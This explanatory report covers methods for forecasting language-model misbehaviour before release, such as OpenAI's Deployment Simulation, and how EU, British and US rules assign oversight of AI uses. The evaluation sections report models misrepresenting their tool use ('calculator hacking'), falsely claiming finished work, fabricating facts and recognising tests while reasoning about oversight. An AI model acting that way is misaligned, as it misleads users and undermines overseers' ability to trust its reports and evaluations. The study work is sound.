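*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that estimates how often a rare event happens using only a model's replies. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, suppose one prompt in ten gets a reply of more than 1,000 words. The method makes small changes to those prompts and keeps the new versions whose replies are still over 1,000 words. If one in ten of these gets a reply of more than 3,000 words, and a further round finds that one in ten of those gets more than 10,000, then the chance of a reply that long is about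 $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long replies.

However, the method makes its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words, unlike the prompts people write. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

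Such methods also help distinguish between models that look equally good. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the inputs most likely to cause errors, then corrects for that selection. It finds that models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same task can still have failure rates that differ by a factor of 2.4, a difference that rounded scores would hide.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

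All of these estimates are only as good as the requests behind them, and the best source of realistic requests is real use. A new model has no users yet, but the previous one does. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which gives the old model's conversations to the new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

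1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
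5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to explain a contract and then asked whether they could cancel it. The simulation keeps the explanation and has GPT-5.4 answer the question about cancelling. This tests contract advice without anyone having to decide in advance that it is worth testing.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime, and claims to have finished work that the model hadn't done. For three releases, they reconstructed the forecasts afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release, then improved the method and registered final ones after the release but before looking at the results.

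### How accurate the forecasts were

The main comparison was with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which use real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says these tests are deliberately difficult, so their error rates aren't typical of ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 21% of the relevant challenging tests and disallowed sexual content in 6.7%. In real use, disallowed sexual content was the more common of the two, appearing in 0.11% of replies, compared with 0.06% for harassment.

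The researchers first checked whether each method could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three model changes, 13 of the rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. When smaller changes were included, Deployment Simulation was right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16. Getting the direction of a tiny change wrong does little harm, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large, so the 92% somewhat overstates how reliable the predictions would be in practice.

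The forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some were much more accurate than others, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show (all figures are per 100,000 replies).

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
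| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that the rate would stay the same would have been more accurate.

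That simple assumption did about as well overall as Deployment Simulation, although Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. The method seems useful for detecting large changes, but it adds errors where little has changed.

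The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but theirs often didn't. They calculate that without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. If they are right, details of the system around a model can greatly change how often it misbehaves, so tests of the model alone can be misleading.

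The forecast can match the rate measured after release even if both are wrong, because the same AI graders produced both. If the graders miss half of the model's lies before release and half afterwards, the forecast will still look accurate. Some graders also detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and they would become less accurate if future models reasoned less openly.

There is less evidence that the audit for new misbehaviours works. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, and the researchers know of no other important new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. But this is only one success, and calculator hacking was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they designed the audit of real conversations to detect any new type of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, assuming that it would catch anything appearing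 ten times in the sample. A misbehaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

### Whether the models recognised the test

Tests before release are less informative if a model can recognise them and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues compared transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real conversations, simulated conversations and several conventional tests. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. They also used an AI monitor to measure how often the original model had reasoned about how people might be overseeing or grading it.

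| Source of transcript | Classified as a test | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29% |

Conventional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

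This is strong evidence that replayed conversations are much harder to recognise than conventional tests. It is slightly weaker evidence about forecasts for a new model, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

AI agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use online services. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore used another language model to imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, an AI judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when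 the imitator also had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company tested whether WildChat, a collection of a million public conversations from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. People agreed to make these conversations public in return for free use of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write a new final reply for 100,000 of the conversations.

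The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less often in real use, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use them to find out roughly which problems are common, but should hesitate to use them to rank two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviours involving agents and tools, such as false claims about background work. This is not surprising, since most WildChat conversations are short. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

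Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the grader became much worse at judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty. For ordinary chat, old and narrow public data may therefore limit outsiders more than not seeing the reasoning. Developers could help build newer datasets from users who consent and check them against private data, as OpenAI did here.

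### What a sample of conversations leaves out

Rare and severe harms are the most obvious gap. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 500 times in 100 million messages. That rate may be tolerable for rude replies but not for useful help with a biological weapon. A sample of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI therefore also continues to use adversarial tests.

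Past conversations also can't include uses that didn't exist at the time. Few people ask a model to run their accounts if they know it can't, but they may start when a better model arrives or the developer connects the model to a bank. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities. Even without such a change, misbehaviour rates for a single model varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between successive models. Using the most recent conversations should help with gradual shifts in use, but not with a use that nobody has tried.

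Other harms, such as a landlord turning away a tenant on a chatbot's advice, don't appear in the transcript. A grader that reads one reply at a time will miss most biased hiring decisions too. The simulation also produces only one new reply per conversation, so it can't follow a user who becomes more dependent on the model over several weeks. Longer simulations brought no meaningful improvement in the researchers' early experiments, and they probably couldn't cover weeks of use either.

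Finally, the main study covered only part of OpenAI's traffic. It used ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. The separate coding experiment used only sessions by OpenAI employees.

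These exclusions remove many of the uses that matter most for third parties. A recruiter who uploads a CV to ChatGPT is missing because of the attachment. A company that screens CVs through the API is missing altogether, as a hospital that uses it to write discharge summaries would be. Systems built on the API have their own instructions, filters and users, so even a perfect forecast for ChatGPT could be badly wrong for them. A company that keeps its past requests, and has permission to reuse them, could replay them through a new model before switching to it, but the ChatGPT results don't show how accurate the resulting forecast would be.

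## Assigning uses to sector regulators

Another possible reply to the claim that there are too many contexts to assess is that the work is already divided among sector regulators, so each needs to judge only the uses in its own field. Medical regulators know about devices, financial supervisors about lending, employment authorities about hiring, and transport regulators about aircraft and trains. OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT conversations left out hospital software and hiring tools built through the API, but regulators already oversee hospitals and employers.

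Regulators also have powers that researchers lack, such as ordering a company to stop selling an unsafe dosing tool. But assigning uses to sector regulators assumes that every dangerous use has a regulator who is able to examine the product.

### A medical device built on a general-purpose model

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads a child's record and suggests a dose of medicine, which a pharmacist then confirms. The program runs on another company's language model. In the EU, it would go through roughly these steps:

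1. The manufacturer states the intended purpose, including which medicines and patients the program is for and who will use it.
2. It works out what could go wrong, such as an out-of-date weight in the record or a confusion between milligrams and millilitres, and adds safeguards.
3. It collects clinical evidence that the suggested doses are right for these patients. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, it may test the program in real conditions before release, alone or with a hospital.
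4. A notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated to assess products, reviews the evidence and the manufacturer's procedures for design, testing and correcting faults.
5. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and the manufacturer can sell the program. National authorities can still order its withdrawal later.

Under the AI Act, the review will also cover some risks that get less attention in older device law, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. The manufacturer can address these through its existing risk and quality procedures.

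The best argument for leaving uses to sector regulators is that a test for one specific use can be about as well defined as a test for a single-purpose system. Reviewers assessing a model for drug dosing, for example, have a stated purpose and a known kind of input, and a pharmacist can say which doses are correct. The reviewers don't need to assess unrelated abilities, such as how well the model writes stories.

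The review has weaknesses, though. Like other downstream firms, the manufacturer depends on the developer's documents. If the developer retires that model version, somebody has to decide whether the replacement changes the program enough to need a new review. A notified body that knows infusion pumps well may also know little about language models. The amendments address this with a list of codes for types of product and AI technology, which authorities will use to specify what each body is competent to assess. Meanwhile, bodies approved under the older product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

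The certificate also covers only this program. A doctor could ask a general chatbot for the same dose, but nobody has reviewed the chatbot for that purpose.

### How the AI Act sorts uses

The AI Act identifies high-risk systems through two lists. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that Annex I lists EU product laws covering goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Annex III lists uses, regardless of the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples.

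| | Annex I, Section A | Annex I, Section B | Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Civil aviation, machinery | Hiring, credit scoring, exams |
| Source of the AI requirements | AI Act, alongside the product law | Mainly the product law | AI Act |
| Usual check before sale | Notified body, or the manufacturer where the product law allows | Set by the product law | The provider itself, except for some biometric systems |

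Two changes give sector law a larger role. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026, after complaints about overlapping rules, and the Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give enough protection that it can limit the AI Act's duties.

The last row of the table matters for the reply because no regulator normally examines a CV screener before it goes on sale. The provider decides whether its system is high-risk and carries out the assessment, and the authorities supervise. An employment regulator may know a lot about discrimination in hiring, but it might first hear of a screener when somebody complains.

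Some systems are not classed as high-risk even though their use is on the list. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains that a filter in Article 6(3) can exclude systems that do only preparatory or supporting work and don't materially influence a decision. A program that files applications by job title could qualify, but not one that scores the applicants. The filter does not apply to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system, so an authority can at least find the system and ask for that reasoning.

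### General-purpose systems under the draft guidelines

A general assistant can sort CVs, mark exams and suggest doses, so either list might cover it. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, it counts as high-risk if its provider offers it for general use without excluding high-risk uses. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts, usage policy and sales material.

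This is fairly close to the Council's 2022 proposal, including the opt-out that Hacker and colleagues expected to be useless. But the draft guidelines seem more lenient than the Council's good-faith test, because foreseeable misuse doesn't count as part of the intended purpose. A provider that consistently rules out use in hiring, and never advertises it, could apparently avoid the high-risk category even if it suspects recruiters will ignore the exclusion.

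The duty may then pass to the recruiter's employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A large employer that sets up an assistant to rank applicants should be able to learn this from its lawyers, but a manager who pastes a few CVs into a chatbot probably won't realise they have taken on a duty, and the employment regulator won't know either. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility passes from one party to another.

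According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. A hiring tool, for example, would still fall under Annex III if separate AI agents handled the search, the summary and the ranking.

The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission took comments until 23 July, and its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still presented them as a draft in September. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

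### Postponed duties and a central supervisor

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties of general-purpose model developers have applied since August 2025, 28 months before those for hiring tools and three years before those for medical devices. Older laws on medical devices and discrimination still apply in the meantime.

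The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards weren't ready and some member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Without such standards, a notified body may know that a dosing program has to be accurate and robust but have no agreed way to test whether it is. Even regulators who know their field well need standards like these when the technology is new to them.

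Some products will be exempt from the new duties for longer. A system already on the market when its duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, a vendor may have a reason to keep an old model in its CV screener.

The amendments also gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, since 2 August 2026 it has been the only authority that can enforce the Act against AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as Anthropic's Claude chatbot.

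The AI Office's new powers have exceptions for products covered by Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems provided by banks, police and border authorities. These exceptions leave much of the work with sector regulators. Orrick's summary of the amendments mentions the new powers but not the exceptions.

For hiring, the result is a bit odd. The AI Office supervises a CV screener sold by the model's own developer, but a national authority supervises a nearly identical one that a software company builds on the same model. An employer that only uses either screener also answers to a national authority. That authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the developer's screener, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

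### Britain, the United States and the wider survey

Britain has no general AI law and relies on its existing regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI, of which 12 are binding. All 12 are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none puts a duty on a model's developer. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test models, but it tests those that companies choose to submit and can't order a company to change one.

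The survey covers the EU, Britain and 18 other jurisdictions. It leaves out the United States and China because the most capable models come from there. It found 382 provisions in 101 laws, strategies and guidance documents. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and about a quarter come from documents that govern a single sector. Outside the EU, no surveyed jurisdiction legally requires model developers to report serious incidents.

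Financial services offer the best evidence for relying on sector regulators. None of the five financial documents in the survey is a statute, yet Schwab and colleagues classify 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable, because a supervisor will probably raise a bank's failure to comply at its next review. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence. Supervisors that already review or license firms can act without waiting for a new law.

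Sector rules rarely apply to the model itself. Of the 97 sector provisions, four call for evaluating the developer's own model, and none of the four is enforceable. Sector rules also keep triggers designed for other problems, so a bank may not have to report a serious AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has partly fixed this by telling firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes.

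These counts probably understate what sector regulators can do. Schwab and colleagues included only provisions that deliberately address general-purpose AI, so an ordinary law on medical devices or discrimination doesn't count even if it applies to an AI product. A document's legal form can also understate its influence. An expert from Japan told them that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

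Only the EU and South Korea base duties on a property of the model itself. South Korea's threshold for training computation is ten times the EU's, and South Korea also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model between the two thresholds can therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from what a product is for. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to a doctor is not legally a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the doctor must be able to check the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software. This condition is harder to apply to a language model, which can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Software that advises patients can't use this exemption,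 but a separate one covers software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle.

Since 2022 Congress has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is useful when a device relies on a model that will change, but the plan has to describe the changes in advance. That is easier for scheduled retraining than for a switch to a model that another company hasn't built yet.

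The FDA's authority doesn't cover every medical question people ask a chatbot. A developer that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims for it will generally stay outside device review.

### Companionship and general advice

A companion app, which offers friendship or romance with an AI character, is hard to assign to any sector. It doesn't treat illness, lend money or hire anyone, yet a lonely teenager may talk to it for hours a day. Annex III doesn't list companionship, and Arthur Cox explains that under the draft guidelines, a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses can't be high-risk under that annex.

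The AI Act still bans the app from harmful manipulation and from exploiting vulnerable people, and data-protection law applies to whatever users reveal. But these rules don't require anyone to test, before release, whether regular users become more isolated.

EU institutions have noticed the gap but have not yet filled it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed AI companions in November 2026 as a possible subject for its advice. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses only within the areas already listed, such as employment and education. A new area for companionship would probably need an amendment by the Parliament and the Council.

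General advice raises a different problem because it falls under too many sectors. In one conversation, someone might ask an assistant about chest pain, a debt and an eviction notice. These questions fall to a medical regulator, a financial supervisor and a housing authority respectively, but the provider hasn't designed the assistant specifically for any of those sectors. The draft guidelines would classify such an assistant as high-risk unless the provider excluded the high-risk uses. Users would still ask about chest pain even if an exclusion settled the provider's legal position.

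Consumer protection agencies that cover every sector could fill part of this gap. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies first resisted the national consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. Such disclosure is fairly easy to request and check. Finding out whether an AI companion harms its users would take much more expertise and probably months of observation.

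In the EU, the AI Office is the natural supervisor for a general assistant that a developer builds on its own model, because the Office's authority doesn't depend on the subject of the conversation. But it can enforce only the duties in the AI Act. It also doesn't normally supervise a companion app that a small company builds on another developer's model, unless the app is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

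### One fault in many sectors

Suppose a model occasionally drops the word "not" when it summarises a long document. A hospital's summary then recommends a drug that the patient must not have, a bank's summary lists missed payments for a reliable customer, and a recruiter's summary wrongly describes an applicant as having been dismissed. If the medical, financial and employment regulators each investigate only after ten similar reports, and each receives six, none of them will investigate, despite 18 reports of the same fault.

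Schwab and colleagues found that each reporting duty in their survey covers only what one organisation controls, such as a developer's own model or a bank's own systems. No jurisdiction they surveyed had created a body to combine the reports, so there was nobody to tell about a harm that can be seen only across several models or deployments.

Even if a regulator noticed the fault and ordered the hospital's supplier to add a check, the bank and the recruiter would still have the problem until the developer corrected the model. The AI Office has an advantage over sector regulators here because it can deal with the developer directly. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where the EU was affected, and what they changed afterwards. But those incidents had already made headlines, and small errors scattered across hospitals and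 banks would be harder to connect.

Some financial rules already require firms to group their incidents and look for a common cause. A shared database could make this possible across sectors if each report named the model and its version. A hospital may not know these details unless its supplier is obliged to provide them. Schwab and colleagues suggest that other countries keep databases using the EU code's categories of harm and share them with the AI Office. Those categories would suit a cyberattack better than an error such as a "not" left out of a text.

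### Expertise and access

A sector regulator also needs staff who can test a language model, and access to the model. The late creation of national authorities in the EU is a bad sign for staffing. The July amendments call for the AI Office to have adequate resources, including permanent staff with technical expertise, but make this subject to the ordinary budget procedure and specify no amount.

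The people with technical knowledge often work for bodies without legal power. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI, about four in five of which existed before they took on that work. Nearly half have enforcement powers. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four do, and one of those has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

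The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and explain them, inspect their premises, and bring in outside experts. A national regulator examining hospital software that suggests doses has authority over the software's manufacturer, which may have only paid access to the model through an API. That access is enough to test the suggested doses, but not to find out what data the model was trained on or whether its developer has seen a given fault elsewhere.

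Even the AI Office relies heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, other advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training computation and test results itself. The Future Society employs one of the survey's co-authors, so the letter and the survey are not entirely independent.

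One remedy is for a country to have a single technical institute test products for all its regulators, so that the medical and financial authorities wouldn't each have to recruit their own specialists. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could do this without gaining power to punish companies, since the regulator that asked for the test would decide how to act on the result. But a regulator's power over a hospital supplier doesn't oblige the model's developer to cooperate, so the institute would still need a legal right of access to the model for faults it can't investigate from the outside.

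## Assessing a particular deployment

A benefits office knows about its own chatbot from the start, while a regulator may not hear about it until somebody complains. The office also knows its claimants, its rules and what happens to people who get bad advice. Hacker and colleagues argued for putting most duties on deployers, each of which would assess only its own use, and their argument relied on deployers having this kind of knowledge.

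Assessing each deployment separately spreads the work over more people without reducing it. If 2,000 benefits offices each spent 300 hours testing much the same chatbot, they would spend 600,000 hours in total and repeat a lot of each other's work. This approach also relies on each office having the skill to test a chatbot and the will to look for faults in something it has already paid for.

### A benefits office tests its chatbot

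Suppose a town's benefits office wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. A software supplier has built it on another company's language model. All the figures in this example are invented. The office could go through seven steps:

1. Describe the use. The chatbot will answer about 10,000 questions a month. It will explain the rules but not decide claims.
2. Identify the people affected. They include claimants, their children, and landlords waiting for rent. Some claimants read the local language poorly or have nobody to check an answer with.
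3. Obtain evidence from the developer and the supplier. The office asks which languages they tested, what faults they know of, and whether they will announce a change of model.
4. Test locally. Staff put 600 real questions from past letters and calls to the chatbot and compare the answers with the current rules. They find that 24 answers (4%) are wrong in a way that could cost someone money.
5. Set up human review and a complaint route. Caseworkers read each day's answers and send a correction when they spot a mistake. To measure how well this works, the office slips known errors into the pile, and the caseworkers catch 60% of them. Claimants can also ask for a person or dispute an answer.
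6. Decide whether to launch the chatbot, restrict it or drop it.
7. Set a date for reassessment, say in six months, or sooner if the model or the benefit rules change.

The office can now estimate the harm. Suppose a quarter of the people who receive an uncorrected wrong answer act on it and lose money. The number harmed each month is

$$10{,}000 \times 4\% \times 40\% \times 25\% = 40$$

where 40% is the share of errors that the caseworkers miss. With only 600 test questions, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 5.9%, which would mean between 27 and 59 people. The last figure in the calculation is the hardest to find out. The office would have to run a trial and phone people who had received wrong answers.

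The reviewers matter about as much as the model. If they get bored after a few months and catch only 30% of errors, the number harmed rises to 70, even though the chatbot is as accurate as before.

Before deciding, the office looks at what the errors have in common. Of the 24 errors, 15 concern how wages affect a benefit, the subject of only 60 of the 600 questions. If the chatbot passes these questions to a caseworker, who answers them correctly, the number harmed falls to 15 a month, but staff have to handle about 1,000 more conversations, which takes some 170 hours at ten minutes each. The office should check the improvement on fresh questions, because it chose the fix by looking at these.

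The restricted chatbot would still harm 15 people a month, or 180 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what claimants have now. If the office's phone line gives wrong answers 2% of the time and nobody checks them, answering the same 10,000 questions by phone would harm 50 people, so the chatbot would be an improvement. The developer could hardly have worked this out, because it has neither the town's questions nor its phone line for comparison.

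### What the EU AI Act requires of a deployer

The EU AI Act's duties for deployers mostly concern high-risk systems, and the office's chatbot may not be one. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. That would include a chatbot that screens applications but probably not one that only explains the rules, even though a wrong explanation can stop someone from applying.

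Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. An office that bought a general-purpose assistant and used it to judge claims would become a provider.

The original provider then has to help. Since the July 2026 amendments, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An office that ignored this warning would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. That may be fair to the original provider, but perhaps not to the claimants, who never saw the warning.

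A supplier that sells a finished high-risk system is in a better position because it must have a written agreement with the model's developer on the information and technical access it will receive. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could help small suppliers with little bargaining power.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties in everyday use, and its *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Neither article will apply to uses such as benefits before December 2027. Together they match the office's seven steps fairly well, with one large exception.

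| Step | What Articles 26 and 27 require for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Describe the use | The process it serves, for how long and how often |
| Identify affected people | The groups affected and the specific harms they risk |
| Obtain evidence | Take account of the provider's information |
| Test locally | No explicit duty |
| Review and complaints | Trained reviewers with authority and support, and a plan for complaints |
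| Decide | Notify the authority of the results |
| Reassess | Update the assessment when the facts change, with no fixed date |

An office could therefore complete its assessment without asking the chatbot a question. It would have to monitor the system once people were using it. If using the system as instructed might create a risk, the office would have to stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. It would also have to tell people when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. A public body may not use a high-risk system if it finds the system is missing from the EU's database.

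The duty to carry out a fundamental-rights assessment falls only on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen CVs is exempt, although it still has the duties in Article 26.

A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. This would save many of the 2,000 offices some work, if their claimants and rules are similar. The July amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also let deployers refer to parts of a data-protection assessment instead of writing them again. The AI Office is to supply a questionnaire for the rest.

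*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that national authorities may ask public bodies for more. If so, a country could require the missing local test.

### New York's record of compliance

There is no record yet of how well deployers comply with Articles 26 and 27, but there is one for New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, which has simpler requirements. Employers must publish their yearly bias audit and tell candidates that they use an automated tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

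The state comptroller examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance website, the state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city's consumer and worker protection agency had missed. The agency had found one. The sample is small and the violations are only potential, but a gap of this size suggests that the agency's low count was due more to weak checks than to employers' compliance.

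The law also makes it easy for employers that disclose nothing to go unnoticed. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying these employers. Their applicants often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

Public bodies in New York have a weak record too. The city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual list, published in March, contained a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools. An earlier state audit found that New York State's agencies were largely left to regulate their own use of AI (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*).

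These audits examined whether organisations and regulators did what they should. They don't show that applicants fared better where employers obeyed the law.

Some deployers may fail because they don't know how to do an assessment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe that many organisations lack the capacity to design their own assessments. Their paper, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offers a standard procedure for outside experts to use. The experts establish who is responsible for what at each stage, interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and score the system against a list of good practices. They then recommend improvements in a report. Unlike a bias audit, the procedure covers how the organisation built and runs the system as well as the system's results.

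Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The second case is fairly close to the benefits office's situation. They also interviewed six specialists. The trials uncovered problems specific to each system, but the researchers ran both trials themselves and describe the evidence as early. Nobody has yet shown that systems assessed this way do less harm.

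### Fairness when nobody knows all the uses

The benefits office's average error rate could hide a much higher rate for some claimants. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask which fairness duties are feasible for a model with unknown uses. They think developers should fix obvious problems, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive. But they don't think a developer can remove bias in general. For example, a model that could no longer produce racist language might be useless for finding clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house.

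Researchers also know little about how bias in a model passes into products built on it. Raman and colleagues therefore want developers to study which biases survive fine-tuning, and to disclose who uses their models and in what fields.

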